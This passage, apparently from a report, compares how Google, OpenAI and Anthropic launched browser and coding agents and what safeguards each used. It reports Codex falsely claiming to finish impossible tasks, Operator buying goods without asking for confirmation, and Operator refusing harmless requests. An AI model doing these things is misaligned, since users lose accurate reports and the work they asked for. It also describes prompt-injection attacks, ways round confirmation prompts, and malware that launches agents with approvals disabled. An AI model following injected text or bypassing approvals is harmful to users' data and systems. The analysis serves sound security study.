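Google's model led on both web tests, but when Browserbase ran WebVoyager, Google's score was nine points lower and OpenAI's was 26 points lower. Google notes that such results depend heavily on the agent's environment and instructions, so the 83.5% it reported for Mariner is a rough guide at best.

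The model card (called a system card in Google's announcement) covers the risks of deliberate misuse (including prompt injection), mistakes by the model (such as clicking the wrong button), and the release of harmful or sensitive content. A separate safety service checked each action the model proposed before the developer's program carried it out, and could block the action or require a person to confirm it. Payments, messages, changes to files and access to health or financial records needed confirmation.

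Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing a required confirmation. When Anthropic launched computer use earlier, it only recommended a human in the loop. But Google relied on the developer's program to pass the confirmation request to the user, so a careless developer could break the rule.

The card has much less on catastrophic risks. Google's policy on these is the Frontier Safety Framework, which is similar in role to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google judged the new model out of scope for assessment under the framework because developers could use it only to control browser and mobile interfaces. This is a weak reason, since a browser can open a mailbox, a bank account or the control panel of a cloud server. Anthropic had also concluded that screen control did not call for stricter safeguards, but it gave separate reasons for weapons, hacking and autonomy.

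### Automatic browsing in Chrome

By October 2025, versions of the new model were already running Mariner and some features of AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Google then built an agent called "auto browse" into Chrome. Tabriz introduced it in *The new era of browsing*, and Google launched it in preview on January 28, 2026, for American subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. AI Pro cost less than a tenth as much as Ultra, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, so many more people could afford this agent than Mariner. Pro subscribers could request 20 tasks a day and Ultra subscribers 200.

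Auto browse also had more access to a user's accounts than the first version of Mariner. It worked across open tabs, and with permission it could sign in to websites through Google's password manager, which did not share the passwords with the model. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists more checks than Mariner had. The user had to approve a plan before the agent started. The agent was meant to ask again before sending a message, submitting a form or opening a site with highly sensitive data, and it could ask users to finalize payments and create accounts themselves. Google held users responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases.

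In December 2025, before it launched auto browse, Google described new defenses against prompt injection in Chrome. A second model, isolated from untrusted content, would vet the agent's actions, and Chrome would restrict the agent to sites relevant to its task. Google still called prompt injection an open challenge, and it launched auto browse with better protection than Mariner had but before the problem was solved.

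### The shutdown

By March 2026 Google had moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, relaying a Wired report, says Google confirmed the changes and said it would use the team's expertise in other products. Google shut Mariner down without warning on May 4, 2026, according to a PC Mag report quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). A notice on Mariner's page said its technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and pointed users to Gemini Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks in the Gemini app.

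Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) gives two reasons for the closure. Agents that work from screenshots need a lot of computing power, which can make them slow, and they sometimes pick the wrong option. Users were also turning to agents such as OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can change files and write code as well as browse. The Decoder reported a shift toward command-line tools while browser agents struggled to attract users.

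These are journalists' explanations, but the first fits what Konzelmann had said a year earlier. When the interviewer objected that screenshots would be too slow, Konzelmann said the team had chosen them so the skill would carry over to software other than websites. An agent that reads a web page's underlying code might work faster, but only on the web. Konzelmann also acknowledged that Mariner needed to be faster. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) still reported weak results from browsing agents in September, after the closure.

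Google continued to develop screen control. Its current developer documentation, *Computer use*, covers desktop and mobile software as well as browsers. Developers can have screenshots scanned for hidden instructions, but they have to turn this on, whereas Anthropic's similar protection runs unless a customer asks to have it turned off. When Google added computer use to its Gemini 3.5 Flash model in June 2026, it said it had trained the model against prompt injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that no published research or results from simulated attacks supported this claim.

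Google also shortened its trials. Mariner had stayed with testers for five months. In May 2026, Google gave trusted testers Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background around the clock. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) says the company was "prioritizing safety in this first release", but it planned to release a beta to American Ultra subscribers the following week.

### Why Google started small

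Google has the most conventional structure of the three companies, yet it kept its first agent in the smallest trial. An ordinary corporation can therefore hold back an agent if its executives choose to. But executives who hold back an agent because it works poorly may not hold back one that works well and is dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that Google was cautious. It said at launch that it was taking an "exploratory and gradual approach" to agents, and it limited Mariner to one tab. On the same day, it gave all developers access to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not to Mariner's control of the browser. When Google opened Mariner to subscribers in May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published research on defending Gemini against prompt injection and said its methods had significantly improved the model's protection.

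But on that same day in May, Pichai told Google's developer conference that the company was "shipping faster than ever" and wanted to get its best models to people as soon as possible. The one-week trial planned for Spark also suggests that Google had no fixed rule requiring long testing. Caution shaped Mariner's safeguards, but there is weaker evidence that it set the release schedule.

Google also had an advertising business to protect. Ads bring in most of its money, and an agent that shops for someone may ignore them. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer raised this problem, Konzelmann agreed that business models would have to change and said no single company could decide how. When Google launched Mariner, it had begun talks with what it called the "web ecosystem". By the time it launched auto browse, it had worked with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target to develop a shared standard for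 purchases by agents.

This sequence would make sense if Google wanted retailers' support before a wide release, but Konzelmann did not say that Google had held Mariner back to protect its advertising. The threat to advertising could also have been a reason to hurry, because if people were going to stop searching for themselves, Google would want them to use its agent. Google did put agents into both Search and Chrome.

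The best-documented explanation is that Mariner was not good enough. Google admitted that it was slow and unreliable, and Konzelmann said there was "a reason we launched this as a research prototype". The first version also stopped people from using their own browsers. The second needed cloud machines, and Google noted on its help page that their capacity was limited. An expensive subscription was a practical way to limit demand.

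Yet Anthropic's computer use was also slow and error-prone, and Anthropic offered it to every developer. The intended users may explain part of the difference. Developers can test an unreliable tool and build around its faults, while people who install a browser extension expect it to work. That does not explain why Google made developers wait until October 2025. By then, Google's model led on the web tests that Google reported. Google gave developers much the same access that Anthropic had given them a year earlier, without having changed its corporate structure in the meantime.

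## OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025

OpenAI released Operator, its first screen-controlling agent, on January 23, 2025, three months after Anthropic released computer use and six weeks after Google announced Mariner. Earlier that month, the technology news site The Information had reported that fear of prompt injection was delaying the product. Landymore summarized the report for Futurism in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, writing that Anthropic's "laissez faire" release had surprised some OpenAI staff. They felt that Anthropic had acknowledged the danger and then done little more than advise developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

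Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, made a similar criticism under his own name. He said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for releasing an agent with so few safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024, updated in January).

### How far to trust a competitor

These critics had an interest in defending OpenAI's product. OpenAI's launch credits list Zaremba among Operator's leadership, and a late release looks better if it was delayed out of caution. The other critics were anonymous.

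Still, OpenAI had named safety as the obstacle before it had to explain why a rival launched first. At its developer conference in early October 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was asked what was holding back agents that control computers. "Safety and alignment," he said, according to a transcript published by the podcast Latent Space. He thought the models were getting close to being capable enough, but that making agents safe and trustworthy would take longer.

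Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude had shown that the staff were also right about the central fact. But "laissez faire" is too harsh a description of the whole release, since Anthropic had trained Claude to resist prompt injection and built safeguards against misuse by customers.

OpenAI's delay is harder to measure. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by TechCentral, its leadership told staff on November 13, 2024, that Operator would come out in January as a research preview and through the API. The preview came out in January as planned, but the developer version slipped to March. If fear of prompt injection delayed the preview, it probably did so before that November meeting, and neither Landymore nor The Decoder gives an earlier target date.

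OpenAI may also have needed the time to make the agent work. *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, compared with 22% for Claude in October. The launch date alone therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was waiting for a better model or for better safeguards.

Zaremba's remark about hate also raises the question of whether people judge the two companies by the same standard. If he was right, a reputation for safety lets a company take risks that would bring its rivals heavy criticism. Early coverage offers a little support for this. Two days after the computer-use launch, Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) observed that Anthropic "stole a march" on OpenAI despite presenting itself as the more safety-conscious of the two. Axios treated the launch as a sign that both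 companies now believed in making AI safer by getting it to the public quickly, not as a scandal. But one mild article is weak evidence, and nobody can know how the press would have treated OpenAI in Anthropic's place.

### A browser on OpenAI's servers

Operator controlled a copy of the Chrome browser that OpenAI hosted in the cloud. Users typed a request, such as a grocery order or a restaurant booking, and could watch the agent click through websites. Operator was available only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive individual plan at $200 a month. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI called this "starting small" and said it planned to extend access to cheaper subscriptions once it was confident that the agent was safe and usable at scale.

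OpenAI built four controls into the product:

- In takeover mode, the user typed passwords and card details into the remote browser, and Operator took no screenshots in the meantime.
- Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email.
- It was trained to decline some tasks altogether, including bank transfers and decisions about job applications.
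- On sensitive sites such as email, watch mode paused the agent if the user stopped paying attention or left the page.

Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so its users got such controls and a sandbox automatically, while each developer using Claude had to decide whether to build the controls.

Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, noted that Operator's interface closely resembled Anthropic's October demonstration and judged OpenAI's version "much more of a product". He doubted that Operator's defenses against prompt injection would hold once outsiders began attacking it. He advised users to start a new session for every task, so that a hijacked agent could not access accounts they had logged into earlier, and to wipe the session after paying for anything.

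### Errors and confirmations

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes everyday failures in much more detail than Anthropic's launch documents did. It divides the dangers into three groups: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a website that attacks the agent.

OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors, eight of which users could have undone within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong item from a restaurant, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

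With only 100 tasks, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. OpenAI also had to guess what people would ask for, because nobody outside the company was using Operator yet. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often the model on its own made mistakes on simple errands, and the finished product should have made fewer.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied equally to the five serious errors, about one task in 200 would still go badly wrong. Someone who gave Operator two tasks a day would encounter such an error about every three months.

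In a test of 607 tasks involving risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. To achieve the estimated 90% reduction in risk, users would therefore have to catch almost every mistake Operator asked them to confirm. A user who only glances at an email before approving it may not notice that it is addressed to the wrong person.

The 92% figure also doesn't show which confirmations Operator skipped. Skipping one before a purchase is worse than skipping one before deleting a calendar entry, because the purchase costs the user money.

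In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery accounts, forgetting that they held his card details, and walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone notification that Operator had bought eggs on Instacart, according to his article, which the NZ Herald republished. The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price of a carton Operator had already found elsewhere. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the amount listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

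OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". We can't tell from a single purchase how often this happened, but it is the kind of failure to expect given the 92% figure. Watch mode did not help. Operator carried on after Fowler left, evidently because a grocery site did not count as sensitive, even with a saved credit card.

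OpenAI's caution made Operator more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a standard test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

### Prompt injection

OpenAI tested Operator's resistance to prompt injection with 31 scenarios in which a website or email contained text meant to redirect it. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios when the model had no protection, and in 47% when it had written instructions to be careful. Against the finished model, which OpenAI had also trained to resist, they succeeded in 23%, or about seven scenarios.

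OpenAI chose the scenarios because earlier versions of the model had failed them at some point, so they were not a random sample of attacks. In one respect this makes the result look worse than it was, since most web pages contain no attack and many attacks are clumsier than these. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one that truly concerned them.

In another respect, the choice of attacks makes the results look better, because OpenAI already knew about every attack on the list when it finished the model. The drop from 62% to 23% therefore shows progress on known weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against new attacks. In the American government's tests of Claude, published the same month, a new attack written for the model worked about seven times as often as the best existing one. Those tests used different tools and tasks from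 OpenAI's, so the results can't be used to determine which company's agent was safer.

OpenAI added a second defense, a separate model that monitored the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible attack. This monitor caught 76 of the 77 attempts that OpenAI had collected from people it had asked to attack the system. The one it missed was a borderline case that had not worked on Operator.

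According to the system card, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day by updating it after testers found new attacks in one session. OpenAI could do this so quickly because it ran the monitor itself and did not have to wait for developers to install an update. For attacks that OpenAI has not yet seen, the earlier 79% is probably a better guide than 99%, and even 79% may be too high.

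The monitor raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If these errors are spread evenly, a 30-screen task has about a one in ten chance of being interrupted needlessly. In one example that Willison passed on, a user making a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request" was prompted to confirm that Operator should follow those instructions. Most people will see many more false alarms than attacks, and some will learn to dismiss the warning without reading it.

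Rehberger, the researcher who had tricked Claude, also found a way past Operator's confirmations. Operator usually requested confirmation before submitting a form, but some web pages send text to their owner as the user types. Willison (2025) reported in *3 posts tagged “openai-operator”* that Operator's protection did not cover such pages, so an attacker could collect private information without triggering a confirmation request. OpenAI had tested how often Operator requested confirmation before actions it recognized as risky, but Operator did not recognize typing into these pages as one of them.

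OpenAI recruited outside testers from 20 countries but advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, because Operator was connected to the real internet. Some built imitation websites and mailboxes for their attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might not include the worst cases and gave this as a reason for limiting the first release.

### The developer release

On March 11, 2025, OpenAI offered developers the model behind Operator, which they could connect to their own computers. Anthropic's customers had been doing this with Claude for nearly five months.

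OpenAI added a section on the new risks to the system card. The model was less reliable outside a browser. A successful prompt injection could do more damage on a developer's own machine than in a hosted browser. Developers could also rewrite the model's standing instructions, which made it easier to get around its refusals, and could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale.

OpenAI responded to these problems much as Anthropic had. It supplied a ready-made container, recommended human oversight, and asked developers to isolate the model in something like a virtual machine and review its actions regularly. OpenAI staff had reportedly found similar advice inadequate when Anthropic gave it.

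OpenAI's release differed from Anthropic's in two important ways. OpenAI admitted only selected developers from its higher usage tiers, whereas Anthropic had admitted anyone with an account. OpenAI also kept Operator's checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites, which warned a developer's program about suspicious pages, but the developer still had to program a sensible response.

The March release is not a fair test of Zaremba's prediction about hate, because developers could already get a similar tool from Anthropic by then. OpenAI was adding to a risk that another company had introduced.

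### ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which paying subscribers could switch on inside ChatGPT. It combined Operator's browser with a terminal, a research tool that gathers information from many web pages, and connections to services such as Google Drive. A hijacked agent could therefore reach more of a user's data. OpenAI limited what the terminal could download, kept watch mode, and switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so attackers could not extract it.

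OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent's scores with those of two versions of Operator, the original and a later one built on OpenAI's o3 model. Higher scores are better.

| Test of the model alone | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
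| Does not fetch private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The new agent resisted all three kinds of attack better than the original Operator, but did worse than the o3 version on every row except the first. It failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch private data. These scores exclude the monitors and other defenses around the model, so the finished product would have blocked some of those attempts. Still, they show that another six months of work had not solved the problem that reportedly delayed Operator.

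OpenAI did better on the sort of mistake that had cost Fowler $31. In its tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. The overall confirmation rate had hardly changed since January, so the improvement seems to have been in financial transactions, where confirmation mattered most. The size of the improvement is hard to judge, however, because OpenAI had not published a separate figure for purchases by Operator.

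### The biological rating

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk for biological and chemical weapons under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its recent models had been close to the threshold and the agent was slightly more capable than they were. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that assesses such risks, recommended the rating and later judged the safeguards sufficient.

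In May, Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out a similar danger. The two companies had different legal structures but made much the same decision within two months of each other.

SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks that did not require several sources, it was no better than o3. In another test, people without a biology background took quizzes about making two biological agents, with or without ChatGPT agent's help. The help made no large difference, but the study was too small to detect a modest one.

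The new safeguards, which covered all of the agent's traffic, included a classifier that flagged anything related to biology and a second model that determined whether the user could see it. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities before launch.

Operator had been far below this level in January. It completed 1% of a set of tasks involving biological design tools and suppliers, partly because it misread long strings of letters on the screen. It also misread Bitcoin addresses and passwords for online services. On one test of setting up a Bitcoin wallet, it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o working through text. This supports Anthropic's view that screen control by itself added little to catastrophic risk in that generation of models.

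It also weakens Anthropic's case for hurrying. Anthropic had wanted to introduce computer use before its models became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. OpenAI started three months later and still had almost six months of public use before its own models reached that point.

### Few people kept using it

About four million paying subscribers used ChatGPT agent each week around its launch, but the number fell below one million within a few months, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* The peak was about 11% of paying users, but well under 1% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of those weekly users would use the agent. It halved its forecast of revenue from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

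These numbers come from one unnamed person who knew about the project and who also said people did not know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. Google's decision to close Mariner the following May fits that account. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that OpenAI itself later turned to its coding agent, bringing Codex's abilities into a product called ChatGPT Work.

Because use later fell, OpenAI seems in hindsight to have lost little by the delay. It would have gained little from releasing a consumer agent three months earlier if most people tried it and left. OpenAI could not have known this in the autumn of 2024, when Altman was telling developers that agents would change how the world works, so it may have thought it was giving up a lot by waiting.

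### What three months bought

Unlike Claude's users in October, Operator's users in January had, without any setup, a browser separate from their own computer, an agent that usually asked before spending money, and a monitor that could stop the agent during an attack. This made Operator substantially safer for ordinary consumers, who are unlikely to know what a virtual machine is.

Waiting can explain only part of it. OpenAI hosted the browser because it was building a consumer product, and it would probably have done the same in October. The monitor improved by 20 percentage points in a single day once testers had found the right attacks, which suggests that a few weeks of determined attacks before launch might have helped more than a few months of delay. When OpenAI began offering the agent to developers in March, it handed much of the work of isolating and supervising it back to them.

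Even with that time, OpenAI launched Operator without having solved prompt injection, as Anthropic had done with its own agent. But Operator had more safeguards against attackers, and only a small group of users was exposed to the risk.

The November plan came from OpenAI's leadership, and neither Landymore nor The Decoder mentions any role for the nonprofit's board or its safety committee. If caution did delay Operator, managers seem to have decided on the delay, and Anthropic's managers could have made the same decision.

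## Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, from February 2025

Most of ChatGPT agent's users soon gave it up, but coding agents became a large business. Anthropic released Claude Code, the first terminal agent from the three companies, on February 24, 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April and a cloud version of Codex in May, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people use by typing commands. In *Gemini CLI*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had expected terminal tools to remain a niche interest, but changed his mind after hearing from many people who spent hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code.

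### Claude Code on the developer's own computer

Anthropic announced Claude Code as a "limited research preview" alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent worked in the terminal of the developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could search and read code, edit files, run tests and other commands, and send finished work to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The preview does not seem to have been very limited, since Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, gave a one-line command for installing the agent and mentioned only one requirement, a developer account with billing set up.

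According to Anthropic's *Manage permissions and security*, a help page from May 2025, Claude Code could list, search and read files without asking, but needed approval to edit a file, run a command or fetch a web page. Users could also answer "yes, don't ask again". For edits, that answer lasted until the end of the session, while for a command, it permanently approved that command in that project folder.

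These rules matter for prompt injection because an attacker who wants to steal a password through an agent has to get it both to read the password and to send it somewhere. Claude Code could read the password without asking, so the protection came mostly from limits on sending it. Anthropic blocked two common commands for fetching web content, and the user had to approve other ways of going online. Anthropic also supplied a ready-made container with a firewall that let the agent reach only a short list of sites. Inside it, developers could turn off the approval prompts with an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

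The launch post refers readers to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, which covers the Responsible Scaling Policy tests and prompt injection in computer use. Anthropic mentioned no separate safety document for Claude Code. In October 2024, it had given a safety reason for releasing computer use early. For Claude Code, it said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding so that it could improve later models, an ordinary reason that any of the three companies could have given.

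### Codex CLI, April 2025

OpenAI released Codex CLI on April 16 with two new models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) called the tool an "experiment". Like Claude Code, it ran on the developer's computer. Anyone with an OpenAI developer account could try it, though some had to verify their organization before using the new models. OpenAI also offered $1 million in credits to projects that used Codex CLI or OpenAI's models. Unlike Claude Code, Codex CLI was open source, so outsiders could read its code to see how it worked.

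In its early documentation, OpenAI described three levels of freedom:

- In Suggest, the default, Codex could read any file in the project but asked before every edit and almost every command.
- In Auto Edit, it could also change files without asking.
- In Full Auto, it could change files and run commands without asking, but with no network connection and no ability to write outside the project folder.

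On a Mac, Full Auto replaced the user's approval with a sandbox enforced by a feature of the operating system. On Linux there was no sandbox by default, and OpenAI recommended that developers run Codex inside a container. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, looked for the sandbox in the code and found one only for the Mac. A Linux user who chose Full Auto without a container therefore seems to have given up the approvals without getting the sandbox meant to replace them.

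The safety document was again the models' system card. OpenAI had tested o3 and o4-mini for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and rated both below its "High" level in all three.

### Codex in a sealed container, May 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes the cloud version of Codex, released on May 16, as an agent that ran on OpenAI's servers, with a separate container for each task. The container held a copy of the user's project, and Codex could edit the copy and run commands without asking. A task usually took between one and 30 minutes, and a user could start many at once. At the end, the user saw which lines had changed and a log of the commands, and decided whether to accept the work.

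Codex had no internet access during a task. The container first went online to copy the project and download the other software it needed, and OpenAI cut the connection before the agent started work. OpenAI called this release a research preview too, and opened it to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers.

Of the four launches, only this one had its own safety document, OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). It covers four risks: a user who wants malicious software, a prompt injection attack, an error in the code, and a false report from Codex that it has finished a job.

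In OpenAI's early testing, Codex often reported success on impossible tasks, for instance when the code it was supposed to change didn't exist. OpenAI built artificial tasks of this kind and rewarded the model during training for admitting the problem. On such tests, the share of honest answers rose from 15% to 85%. That still leaves about one false report in seven, which is a lot for an agent whose users check its work mainly at the end. False reports of this kind should be rarer in ordinary use, because most real tasks are possible.

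Codex ignored 98% of the prompt injection attacks in a new set that OpenAI had written. Some told the agent to stop work early, and others to give "HACKED!" as its final answer. As with Operator, OpenAI already knew about the attacks it tested, but Codex's safety depended much less on the result. Its container was offline, so an attacker who got control of Codex could not send the user's code anywhere.

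Despite the sandbox, malicious instructions could still reach Codex in the project or in software the project relied on. A hijacked agent could add a backdoor, a hidden way in, to the code it handed back, and the user would have to notice it among the changes.

The addendum also reports that Codex refused 97% of requests for malicious software in a large set of generated tests and 98% in a smaller set written by OpenAI's policy staff. Two new monitors looked for users who made such requests. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below the High level in every category.

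### Internet access after 18 days

On June 3, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let Codex users turn on internet access during tasks, though it stayed off by default. Sam Altman wrote that the choice involved "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks carefully (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). On the same day, OpenAI opened Codex to subscribers on its $20 Plus plan, which gave far more people access to the agent.

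OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns, for example, that when a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, instructions in the bug report could make the agent send part of the user's work to a stranger. To reduce this risk, users could restrict Codex to a list of approved sites and prevent it from sending most kinds of data.

Willison thought the approach sensible but pointed out that any of the 71 sites on OpenAI's ready-made list for downloading common software might give an attacker a way to get data out. A user who chose that list could remove much of this risk, but not all of it, by also limiting Codex to requests that only fetch data.

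OpenAI could have kept Codex offline for longer, but an agent without internet access cannot look up documentation or download a package it turns out to need. The 18 days offline protected the first users, but OpenAI could learn little from public use about attacks on a connected agent, because nobody outside the company had one.

### Asking first, or sealing the agent off

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that prints dates in the wrong format. On the developer's own computer, the agent reads the code, then asks permission to change one file, run the tests, change a second file and run the tests again. The developer can stop the agent at any of these four requests. In a sealed container, the agent does the same work without asking, and ten minutes later the developer gets a list of changed lines. The agent works on a copy there, so if it deletes the wrong folder, the original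 is unaffected.

OpenAI made this comparison in the addendum when it explained what could have gone wrong without the sandbox. An agent on the user's computer could destroy files or misconfigure the machine, and one with a network connection could damage a remote database or send a website so many requests that they amounted to an attack.

A container is safer than approval prompts for long tasks because its limits hold even when nobody is watching. If an agent on the developer's computer asks for approval before each command, a job that takes 60 commands means 60 prompts, and few people will read the last one as carefully as the first. With a container, the user only has to decide whether to accept the finished changes, but that decision is harder because several hundred changed lines take effort to check.

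The container also makes the agent less useful, because the agent cannot use the programs and data on the developer's machine. At launch, users also could not correct Codex while it was working. OpenAI acknowledged that handing a task to a remote agent took longer than editing the code with one. It kept both versions of Codex and expected the two ways of working to merge.

### Gemini CLI, June 2025

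Google released Gemini CLI on June 25. It was open source, ran on the user's computer, and could search the web and fetch pages. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, announced that anyone with a personal Google account could use it for free, with up to 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, which they called the industry's largest allowance.

Like Claude Code and Codex, Gemini CLI asked before changing files or running commands, though reading a file might not need approval, according to Google's documentation. In its entry on Gemini CLI, the AI Agent Index found safety evaluations only in the model cards for the underlying Gemini models, and found no outside testing of the agent.

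Google had opened Project Mariner to subscribers, at $250 a month, only five weeks before it released Gemini CLI, a free agent that could run commands on people's own computers. Mariner needed cloud machines that Google had to pay for, and Gemini CLI did not, which probably explains much of the difference. Competition may explain some of the rest, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had terminal agents. Google ran the smallest trial of a browser agent and the widest release of a coding agent under the same board, so its slow start with Mariner did not reflect a general rule about agents.

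### The Gemini CLI flaw

Two days after the release, the security company Tracebit reported a serious flaw to Google. With the default settings, Gemini CLI could run malicious commands on a user's computer and hide them from view if the user pointed it at a project that an attacker had prepared.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 25 | Google releases Gemini CLI |
| June 27 | Tracebit reports the flaw, and Google gives it priority 2 and severity 4 |
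| July 23 | Google raises it to priority 1 and severity 1 and passes it to the product team |
| July 25 | Google releases a fix in version 0.1.14 |
| July 28 | Agreed date for making the flaw public |

Lower numbers are more serious on both of Google's scales. The report carried the less serious rating for 26 days. Once Google recognized how bad the flaw was, it fixed it in two days. Several other people independently found at least part of the problem during that month. Tracebit, which sells tools for detecting intruders, had a reason to make the flaw sound dramatic, but Google's final rating supports its account.

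Google responded that its security model for the tool centered on sandboxing. In a statement that ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool* also carried, the company pointed out that users without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. But the tool ran without a sandbox by default. Anthropic had taken a similar position when it released computer use.

Tracebit also tried its attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both checked commands more carefully than Gemini CLI before running them, and their models seemed less likely to follow the hidden instructions. Claude Code, the first of the three to be released, had been in public use four months longer than Gemini CLI, which may have helped.

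A later flaw in Gemini CLI affected a setting called "yolo", which turns off approvals. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* explains that in this mode the agent ignored a user's detailed list of permitted commands. The flaw mattered most for companies that ran the agent automatically on messages from strangers, such as bug reports. Google fixed it in version 0.39.1.

### Flaws and misuse in the other agents

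Claude Code and Codex also had security flaws. In August 2025 the security company Cymulate published two in Claude Code, which Anthropic had already fixed. One could let the agent reach files outside the project folder, and the other could let it run commands without approval. On August 7, another security company, Check Point, reported to OpenAI that a malicious project could make Codex CLI run commands without the user's approval. OpenAI released a fix 13 days later, on August 20, compared with 28 days for Google.

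In all of these cases, even a user paying full attention might have seen no approval prompt, because the safeguard depends on the program correctly determining when to show one.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude they were running legitimate security tests.

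Neither approval prompts nor a sandbox on the user's computer can prevent this, because the attacker is the user and can approve everything. The only remaining safeguards are the model's refusals and the company's monitoring. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have held back Claude Code over such crimes either. These cases are known because Anthropic published them, so they do not show that criminals preferred Claude Code to other agents.

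In another attack that August, criminals put malicious code into Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The code checked whether victims had installed Claude Code, Gemini CLI or a similar agent from Amazon. If they had, it started the agent with approvals turned off and used it to search for valuable files.

### Automatic review in place of approval

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on May 22, 2025, after a three-month preview. Computer use was still in beta that September. Codex became generally available in October 2025.

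As developers gave the agents longer tasks, the approval prompts got in the way. Anthropic first dealt with this by adding a sandbox, introduced in *Beyond permission prompts*, that let users choose which folders and internet addresses the agent's commands could reach. Within those limits, Claude could run commands with fewer prompts, and it notified the user if it tried to go beyond them. Codex CLI had offered something similar on Macs from the start.

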